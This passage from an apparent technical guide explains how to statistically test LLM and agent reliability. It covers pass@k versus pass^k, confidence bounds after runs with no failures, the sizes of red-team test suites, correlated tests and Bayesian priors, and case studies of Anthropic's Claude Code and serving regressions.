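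Every model passed every run in this experiment, so the pass-or-fail tests were right to report no regression. The abstract still presents the 0% as a weakness of pass-or-fail testing. The fingerprint results also don't show that the method finds real faults, because Bhardwaj didn't deliberately break any of the agents and leaves such experiments to a later version of the paper. The differences that the fingerprints detected may have been harmless or false alarms.

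The saving from sequential testing is also a best case. With no failures, the test accepts a version as early as its rules allow, which here was after about 22 runs. A version that sometimes failed would have needed more runs. The full system cost nothing because it reused recorded runs, but a new version has none yet, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing it for regressions always requires live runs. AgentAssay's verdict rule uses standard statistics and doesn't depend on these experiments, but the experiments provide little evidence about how well the framework would work in practice.

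### Succeeding once or every time

Researchers who run a task several times report two very different measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

pass^k = s^k

If each run succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds (pass@k) is almost 100%, and the chance that all ten succeed (pass^k) is 35%. Pass@k is a sensible measure when something can pick out the successful attempt, as when a programmer asks for ten versions of a function and keeps one that passes its tests. Rerunning a test until it passes also measures pass@k. The mail sorter has no way to pick out the right answer, so if ten customers send the same message, the shop needs all ten answers to be right.

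The gap between the two measures also helps distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If a sorter's errors are random, as in that example, pass^10 is far below pass@10. If it is always right on 90% of messages and always wrong on the rest, both are 90%.

To estimate pass@k from N runs with c successes, researchers average over every possible choice of k runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula as 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula for pass^k is C(c, k)/C(N, k). With 4 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, the estimates are 83% for pass@k and 3% for pass^k.

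The gap between the measures is large even for recent models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests in which agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task all 20 times was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of succeeding every time, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58.3%, but second by success in all 20 runs, at 46.9%. A team that chose a model by its average score could pass over one of the most dependable models.

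Published results often don't show this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), based on ten runs of each of 500 tasks, criticizes many papers for reporting only the average success rate, often from a single run.

Repeated runs also make it easier to compare two versions of a prompt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves, then uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose status has changed. Suppose the shop runs each of 200 messages five times with the old prompt and five with the new one. Ten messages that the sorter always got right now sometimes fail, and two have moved the other way. If the new prompt made no difference, each of these 12 messages would be equally likely to move in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The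 shop would have good reason to keep the old prompt.

### Consistency in agents that take many steps

The outcome score that Rabanser and colleagues use, (2 × success rate − 1)², falls quickly once an agent's results vary. With five runs, an agent that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with so few runs it will average 0.2 by chance. The researchers thank readers for finding a mistake in how an earlier draft calculated this score, so figures from the first version, released in February 2026, may be out of date.

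Three other scores cover how the agent gets to its result:

- whether it takes the same mix of actions in each run, for example the same proportion of searches and file edits
- whether it takes them in the same order, judged by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one run's list of actions into another's
- whether it uses similar amounts of time, money and other resources

The resource score is exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the types of resource. If cost were the only resource measured, an agent whose costs average $1 with a standard deviation of $0.50 would score 0.61. For the sorter, which takes only one action, only the outcome and resource scores matter. A model that reasons before answering can use very different numbers of tokens in different runs on the same message.

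The 15 models chose similar actions from run to run but varied more in the order in which they took them. Their use of resources varied most on GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover the current generation.

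Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. The sorter's task allows less of this variation, but a shop that moves to a larger model for its accuracy should still measure consistency again.

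## What a test run without failures proves

Suppose the shop's engineers draw 300 messages at random from the mail, compare the sorter's answers with a clerk's, and find no errors. The measured error rate is zero, but the true rate almost certainly isn't. A sorter that makes 20 errors a day passes such a test about 74% of the time. The clean run still puts a likely upper limit on the error rate.

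### From no failures to an upper bound

The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls as the failure probability p rises. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests, the bound is 0.99%. There is also a shortcut. Taking logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

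p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the sorter could still be wrong as much as 1% of the time, or 200 times a day. The shop would need 3,000 clean tests to lower that bound to 20 errors a day, and 60,000 to lower it to one.

The bound means that a sorter with an error rate above 1% would pass the test less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%.

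*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run that ended without failures. The program it describes asks a language model to translate a written description of an engineering system into SysMLv2, a formal modelling language. It then runs a commercial checker on the result and sends any errors back to the model until none remain. Only 51% of first attempts passed the checker, but all 604 cases passed after at most seven repairs. For 604 cases without a failure, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.495% on the failure rate.

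### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the exact upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. If k is zero, only (1 − p)^n remains, so the clean run is a special case. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. A computer has to solve the equation by trial, but most statistical software includes it. For 300 tests of the sorter, the results are:

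| Failures in 300 tests | Measured error rate | 95% upper bound | Errors a day at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 199 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 314 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 417 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 513 |

After n tests without a failure, the upper bound of an exact 95% interval is about 3/n if the interval is one-sided and about 3.7/n if it is two-sided. The two-sided bound is higher because the interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, rather than 5% on one. A report should state which version it uses.

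Zhao applies such a bound to the customer-support model that must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations. The measured rate is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%, so the shop shouldn't accept the model, even though the measured rate is under the limit. Twelve failures in 667 conversations would give these figures. The model may well be good enough, but the test was too small to show it. If the test had covered 1,500 conversations with the same failure rate, the bound would be just under 2.5%.

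### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public test suites that AI developers cite as evidence of safety. Some, such as AdvBench and StrongREJECT, consist of prompts that ask for harmful output, and a run is clean if the model never provides any. Without running any models, Kaur used the number of prompts in each suite to calculate how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every prompt.

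If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, a run of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts has a 73% chance of producing no harmful answers. Lowering that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, and lowering it below 1% takes 4,603. The largest of the eight suites has 2,100. The table gives the chance of a run without failures for suites of four sizes, and the number of errors the mail sorter would make at each failure rate.

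| True failure rate | Sorter's errors a day | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

If a system fails on 1 in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a run without failures below 5%. Seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts.

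The failure rates in the audit are assumptions, and the suites measure different things. XSTest, for example, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The audit therefore shows only how much a suite of each size could establish if its prompts were good, not which suites have good prompts.

Developers often don't publish enough for a reader to work out a bound on the failure rate. In nine public reports on well-known models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both failures and tests.

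### Where a clean run is strong evidence

Kaur mainly argues that a test suite is useful even when it finds no failures. If a given failure rate should produce some failures in a test run, finding none is strong evidence that the actual rate is lower.

To measure this, Kaur compares two possibilities, a failure rate of p and a rate half as high. A clean run of n tests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

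[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Suppose an engineer considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 tests without a failure, the engineer can be about 93% sure of the lower rate. If the choice is instead between 0.1% and 0.05%, the engineer can be only 56% sure of the lower rate after the same result.

The number of tests a team needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that launching a model with the higher rate would do 100 times as much harm as needlessly delaying one with the lower rate. If the two rates seemed equally likely before testing, the team should launch only when the odds favor the lower rate by at least 100 to 1. That takes 915 tests without a failure when the higher rate is 1%, and 9,204 when it is 0.1%.

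Kaur also reports that, at a rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 tests is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true, but it doesn't mean that the clean run would outweigh bad news. A 1% rate should produce about five failures in 520 tests, so even a run with one failure favours the lower rate by 7 to 1, compared with 14 to 1 for a clean run. However, a failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model can fail in that way, while no number of clean tests proves that it can't.

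A skilled tester who hunts for failures can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a tester finds a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the tester finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, matching that would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. But the whole search counts as one trial, even if the tester tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the last. Someone also has to measure the 90% by having the tester search a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says developers almost never report this figure.

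### Repeats are not new cases

The bound of 1% after 300 clean tests holds only if the tests are independent. Suppose the engineers had written 30 messages and run each one ten times. These runs count as 300 independent trials if the sorter's errors are purely random, but as only 30 if it treats each message the same way every time. With 30 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%.

Most sorters fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for the effective number of tests:

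n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs of each message and ρ is the correlation between those runs. ρ is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always pass or fail together.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of tests | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

For the final figure, Kaur recommends a fuller statistical model that gives each message its own failure rate. But a run without failures can't show which row of the table applies, because the correlation describes whether failures come in groups. Unless the shop has measured the correlation in earlier tests, it should assume the worst case and count each message once. If the shop has made its sorter fully repeatable, the last row is exactly right.

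The same problem affects LaVoie and colleagues' 604 cases, which consist of 151 descriptions given to each of four models. Their bound of 0.495% applies to a mixture of the four. A company that uses only one of the models has 151 cases without a failure, which give a bound of 2%.

Repeats can also make it unclear whether a reported failure rate is per prompt or per response. According to Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which Kaur cites, the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the rate per prompt may differ from the rate at which users receive harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, the share of harmful responses could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

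### Test messages that differ from the mail

A bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the engineers had taken their 300 messages from the website's contact form, where a customer can mention only one order. In the emails that make up the rest of the mail, some customers mention two. If these are 0.5% of all messages, the clean run provides no evidence about them, and the sorter could be getting every one wrong. The bound for the whole of the mail is then

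0.995 × 1% + 0.5% ≈ 1.5%

or 300 errors a day instead of 200. The shop can use this sum whenever it knows what share of its mail the test leaves out. If it doesn't know, the clean run sets no limit at all on the error rate in use.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions from real chatbot users. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within the test suites and about 0.06 between test prompts and real questions. This is unsurprising, since the test prompts imitate attacks and most users aren't attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test prompts with.

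Two customers of the same AI company can also see different failure rates from the same model, because they send it different requests or disagree about what counts as a failure. If a support model passes a billing dispute to a person, that is a failure for a company that promised its customers an immediate answer, but not for one that only wanted to avoid wrong advice. Zhao therefore argues that assessors should judge reliability separately for each group of users.

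*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that show how the mix of requests affects a model's success rate. It tested four models, all now old, on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o got 90.9% right on the first set and 55.2% on the second. A user with nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get correct answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same two users would see 89% and 85%. GPT-4o's low score on the second set may partly reflect how the test was run, since the smaller GPT-4o mini got 82% on the same set. Even so, a company can't tell from an average score whether its own mix of requests matters.

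### Missed errors and tuned prompts

The test oracle can also make a run look clean when it isn't. If the clerk or model judge notices only a share s of the sorter's errors, the chance of a clean run rises to (1 − sp)^n and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

After 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% if the judge catches every error and only 1.1% if it catches 90% of them. If it catches 20%, as in the transaction-handling system described earlier, the bound is 5%, or 1,000 errors a day.

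LaVoie and colleagues' checker, for example, detects broken references and mismatched types, but does not check whether the finished model describes the system the engineer asked for. The 604 clean cases therefore provide no evidence on that question, as the researchers acknowledge.

Engineers can also produce a clean run by adjusting the prompt until every test passes. A sorter with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of getting all 300 messages right. But if an engineer tries ten prompts that each have this error rate and make their mistakes on different messages, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score rises to 40%. An engineer who reads the failures and adds an instruction for each will reach a perfect score sooner, perhaps without improving the sorter's answers to any other message. Developers of AI models face the same problem with public test suites, and Kaur recommends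 that independent bodies keep some tests secret. The shop can do this on a small scale by drawing 300 new messages after it has finished the prompt. If the engineers then change the prompt because of a failure, they need another set.

### Why testing can't show extreme reliability

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced these limits long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

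Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the required testing enough, because the most frequent faults show up first and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply add the tests that passed before a fix to those that passed after it. Butler and Finelli argue that having several programs vote doesn't help either, because proving that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

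Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely act but that engineers can test quickly. If the flight system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall to 1.32 years. The mail sorter has some of this advantage, since the shop can send a model many messages at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers also have to check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

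The length of the test is the main obstacle for the sorter. By the rule of three, the shop can claim less than one error in a given period only after an error-free test three times as long. To claim less than one error a day, it needs 60,000 messages sorted without an error, which a clerk could check in 500 hours at 30 seconds each. To claim less than one a year, it needs 21.9 million, which would take one clerk roughly a hundred years of full-time work to check. The provider would have withdrawn the model long before the clerk finished.

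Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument after 20 years and still considered it valid. Faster computers had made long tests cheaper, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

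Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect see putting probabilities on design faults as a waste of resources and an invitation to self-deception. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini criticise sets no numerical target for software errors and relies on good development practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the objectors that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that a calculation is useful even when it shows weak grounds for confidence.

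### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge, called the prior, with the test results. They can also give probabilities that a confidence bound can't, such as the chance that the sorter will get through tomorrow without an error.

If the engineers start with no idea of the error rate and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after n clean tests the chance that the next m messages are all sorted correctly is

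(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean tests, the chance that the next 300 are also clean is about 50%. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini likewise derived a 50% chance that any period without failure is followed by another equally long one. After the same 300 tests, the chance that the sorter handles its next full day of 20,000 messages without a failure is 1.5%.

Useful prior knowledge acts like extra tests. Suppose the shop ran a very similar sorter last year, and its engineers consider that record worth 700 clean tests of the new one. Then n is 1,000 instead of 300, and the 95% upper limit on the error rate falls from 1% to 0.3%, or 60 errors a day. The engineers need good reasons for judging the two sorters alike, because 700 of the 1,000 tests depend on that judgement.

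Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method, HIP-LLM, shows this dependence by using a range of priors instead of one. If the old record could be worth anything from 0 to 700 tests, the shop should report a range of limits, from 1% down to 0.3%. HIP-LLM also estimates a separate success rate for each kind of task and weights these rates by the operational profile. Each estimate can draw on results from related tasks, so results on delivery complaints could help to estimate the error rate on refund complaints when there are only a few of those. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, which suits the sorter but not an agent that remembers earlier work.

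In another approach, *conservative Bayesian inference*, engineers state only what they are sure of and assume the worst about everything else. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) uses this family of methods to find the lowest chance, consistent with the engineers' beliefs, that software will handle its next m requests without failing. Suppose the shop's engineers are 90% sure that the error rate is at most 0.1%, and claim nothing more. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.1% if they are right and just above whatever limit they want to prove if they are wrong. After 300 clean tests, they can be 99% sure that the rate is at most 1%, but only 92% sure that it is at most 0.2%, up from 90% before the tests.

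Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about critical systems. An engineer who has tested a system for a thousand hours can claim a typical time to failure of a million hours only if they essentially believed that figure before testing. A good record with earlier products rarely justifies such a belief. If a team's previous ten systems all met their target, and the team has no other reason for confidence, the chance that the next one will too is 11/12, or about 92%.

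The conservative approach can also allow for tests that aren't independent, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains. When tests may not be independent, a long enough series of clean tests can even reduce confidence, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that the sorter errs on 0.1% of messages and that the tests are independent. The engineer gives the other 10% to the possibility that the sorter errs on 10% of messages and the test messages are so alike that they all pass or all fail together. After 300 clean tests, the engineer should be 88% sure of the better sorter, and after 3,000 only 33% sure. Confidence falls because even the better sorter would probably have made a mistake in 3,000 independent tests, whereas 3,000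 near-copies of one easy message would all pass.

Since neither testing nor prior evidence can establish extreme reliability, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems that don't need it. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Systems that had to be more reliable than that needed a separate protection mechanism. The shop could apply the same principle by letting customers reverse a cancellation before the warehouse acts on it. It might then accept a bound of 20 wrong decisions a day. Establishing that bound takes 3,000 tests without a failure and 25 hours of a clerk's time.

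## Three regressions that passed the tests at Anthropic

In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three changes that made its coding agent, Claude Code, perform worse. A developer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, and the program calls a Claude model repeatedly to read files, edit them and run commands. The model did not change, and companies that called it directly saw no difference. The faults were in the software around the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) says that many apparent model failures start there.

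The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April 2026.

| Change | Released | Undone | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
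| Length limit in the prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

### The lower default effort

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons. Claude Code's default for Opus 4.6 was high, but the model sometimes reasoned so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company made medium the default and explained why in a notice inside the program.

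So the tests detected the loss, but they couldn't show whether users would accept it in return for speed, and Anthropic wrongly guessed that they would. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, yet most users stayed on medium, so the settings alone might have suggested that they were content. The company reversed the change after customers said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks.

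### A bug that needed an idle hour

Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers store intermediate results for recent prompts but drop them after a period without use. A user who returns after an hour therefore has to pay for the model to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to shrink that first request after the break by deleting old reasoning from it.

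A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the most recent block. The model had less and less record of why it had done things, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the stored results. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their usage limits unusually fast.

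The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (which check single pieces of code), end-to-end tests (which run the whole program), automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which the tests apparently didn't cover. An unrelated experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. After users reported the symptoms, engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

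This bug was deterministic, so a single test run would have been enough to catch it. The test could use a mock model, move the clock forward an hour, send three messages, and check that the third request contains the reasoning from both previous answers. To write it, though, someone would have had to think of testing what happens after an idle hour.

Anthropic later tried its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Given all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

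### One line in the prompt

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks and saw no drop in scores on the fixed sets of tasks it had chosen as evaluations. It released the line with the new model on 16 April.

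While investigating users' complaints, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran, how many tasks they contained or whether 3% means three percentage points. The more evaluations it ran, the more likely one was to show a drop by chance, but the drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing a line from a prompt takes little work, so it made sense to act on moderate evidence.

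### How many cases a three-point drop needs

Suppose Claude Code passed 80% of tasks without the length limit and 77% with it. If engineers tried each version on its own 500 tasks, they would expect 100 failures without the limit and 115 with it. But the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 13 from chance alone, so a test of this size would detect the drop only about one time in five.

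Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks a comparison needs. For two versions that each run once on separate tasks, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / δ²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection, and δ is the size of the drop. Each v is the variance of a single result, which is the pass rate times the failure rate, or 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Using that figure for both versions gives

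n = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.03² ≈ 2,800

tasks for each version. (The exact variance at a 77% pass rate raises this to about 2,900.) A drop half as large would need four times as many.

An evaluation with a few hundred tasks could therefore easily have missed Anthropic's 3% drop. Alternatively, the original evaluations may have been large enough but tested skills that the length limit didn't affect. In that case, adding more tasks of the same kind would not have helped.

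### Running both versions on the same cases

When each version gets its own tasks, one may happen to get harder ones. Giving both versions the same tasks, which statisticians call a paired comparison, removes that source of error. Suppose the results on 1,000 tasks are:

| | Passes with the limit | Fails with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the limit | 740 | 60 |
| Fails without the limit | 30 | 170 |

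The pass rates are still 80% and 77%, but the two versions differ on only 90 tasks. The variance of the difference is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03², or about 0.09, instead of 0.32. Replacing v₁ + v₂ with this value in the formula gives about 780 tasks.

How much pairing reduces the number of tasks needed depends on how often the two versions agree. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the paired variance was usually close to the variance of one model alone. Here that would be 0.16, so the comparison would need about 1,400 tasks, half the unpaired number.

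Much of the remaining variance comes from randomness in the models' answers. Engineers can reduce it by running each task several times and averaging the results. In one of Wang's examples, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point attempted 500 coding tasks, and this randomness contributed about six times as much to the standard error as the choice of tasks. If the same ratio applied to the length limit, running each task ten times would cut the number of tasks needed from 1,400 to about 170 but raise the total number of runs from 2,800 to about 3,500. Averaging is therefore useful when good test tasks are scarce.

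Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for averaging repeated answers. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 1, two-thirds of the variance comes from random sampling, and averaging can remove that part. At temperature zero, the total variance is the same, but all of it comes from the choice of questions, so repeating them doesn't help.

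Engineers can also see a regression where there is none. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. If the reported error is half the true one, two identical versions will appear to differ significantly about a third of the time.

In the shop's paired comparison, a clerk reads only the messages on which the old and new prompts give different results. If a day's mail contains 200 of these, the clerk can find out in 100 minutes which prompt made fewer mistakes that day, and how many fewer. The comparison doesn't count the mistakes that the two prompts have in common.

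### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Between 26 March and 7 April, a user might have had the lower effort setting, the deletion bug, both or neither. Anthropic introduced the length limit six days after fixing the deletion bug, and it affected a different set of models. Together, the three regressions made the product seem vaguely and inconsistently worse.

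A fault of this kind is hard to detect in an average. Suppose one session in ten resumes after an idle hour, and the deletion bug lowers the success rate of those sessions from 80% to 60%. The average over all sessions falls by only two points, and an unpaired comparison would need about 6,500 sessions each from before and after the change to detect the drop. A comparison limited to resumed sessions would need about 80 from each period, but engineers would make it only if they already suspected that idle time mattered.

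Some users looked for evidence themselves. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to research less before editing code and to reason less deeply. Such an audit can detect a change in behaviour without anyone judging whether each task succeeded, but it can't easily identify the cause, because the tasks may have changed too. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

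InfoQ also quotes a Reddit user who points out that a person working with the agent can see a drop in quality and correct it, while in an automated pipeline the drop may not show until several tasks later. The mail sorter is like the automated pipeline, since customers complain only once an order has gone wrong.

### The serving faults of 2025

Anthropic had failed to catch a different set of faults the previous summer. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), from 5 August a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first, it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

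Even if every misrouted request had failed, the early stage would have lowered a model's overall success rate only from 80% to 79.4%, and an unpaired comparison would have needed about 62,000 cases per version to detect the drop. With 16% of requests misrouted, it would have needed about 180. The harm was also uneven, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

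Two other bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes removed the most probable token from the list the server picks from, depending partly on the batch size. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, but a sorter that outputs one word has no later step in which to recover. Unlike the Claude Code changes, these bugs affected companies that called the models directly, and pinning the model version would not have protected them.

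Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use, where a routing error would show up. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that Mike Hearn, writing on the forum Hacker News, criticised the emphasis on evaluations and the apparent lack of unit tests. His criticism seems fair for the missing token, because a program can check directly whether the top-scoring token is still on the list, without inferring its absence from a small fall in average quality.

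### The remedies and the misses they address

After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This addresses the length limit if the evaluations include enough of the kinds of tasks a new line might affect. The company will also continue removing lines one at a time to measure their effects, but this can miss lines that overlap. If either of two lines is enough to make answers too short, removing only one changes nothing.

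In response to the deletion bug, Anthropic is giving its automated reviewer access to more of the related code and having more staff use the public version of Claude Code. Having more staff use that version might not have been enough alone to catch the bug, because the display change hid it in most command-line sessions there too.

Anthropic also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent. A gradual rollout gives the new version to a small share of users first, and a soak period is a fixed wait before more users get it, so that slow or unusual problems have time to appear. These measures best fit the lower default effort, because the tests couldn't predict how users would react to it. They would also have reduced the damage from the length limit. If only 5% of users had received it in the first four days, the other 95% would never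 have had it.

If the company chooses the first users at random, everyone else serves as a comparison group, and a difference in complaints between the groups is much easier to interpret than a general rise. Detecting a difference can still take many sessions. If complaints double from 1 to 2 per 1,000 sessions, each group needs about 23,500 sessions for an 80% chance of detection. The rule might also have let the deletion bug through, since Anthropic regarded that change as an efficiency improvement and may not have expected it to affect intelligence.

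By October 2026, the Claude Code team was putting changes behind switches that it could turn off quickly, and trying them on staff before releasing them in stages (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Between June and September, the number of code changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. The total number of reversals may not have fallen, since twice as many changes at 60% of the old rate would mean 20% more reversals. The share reversed also includes only faults that someone noticed.

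## Failures that repeat on the same inputs, and what voting cannot fix

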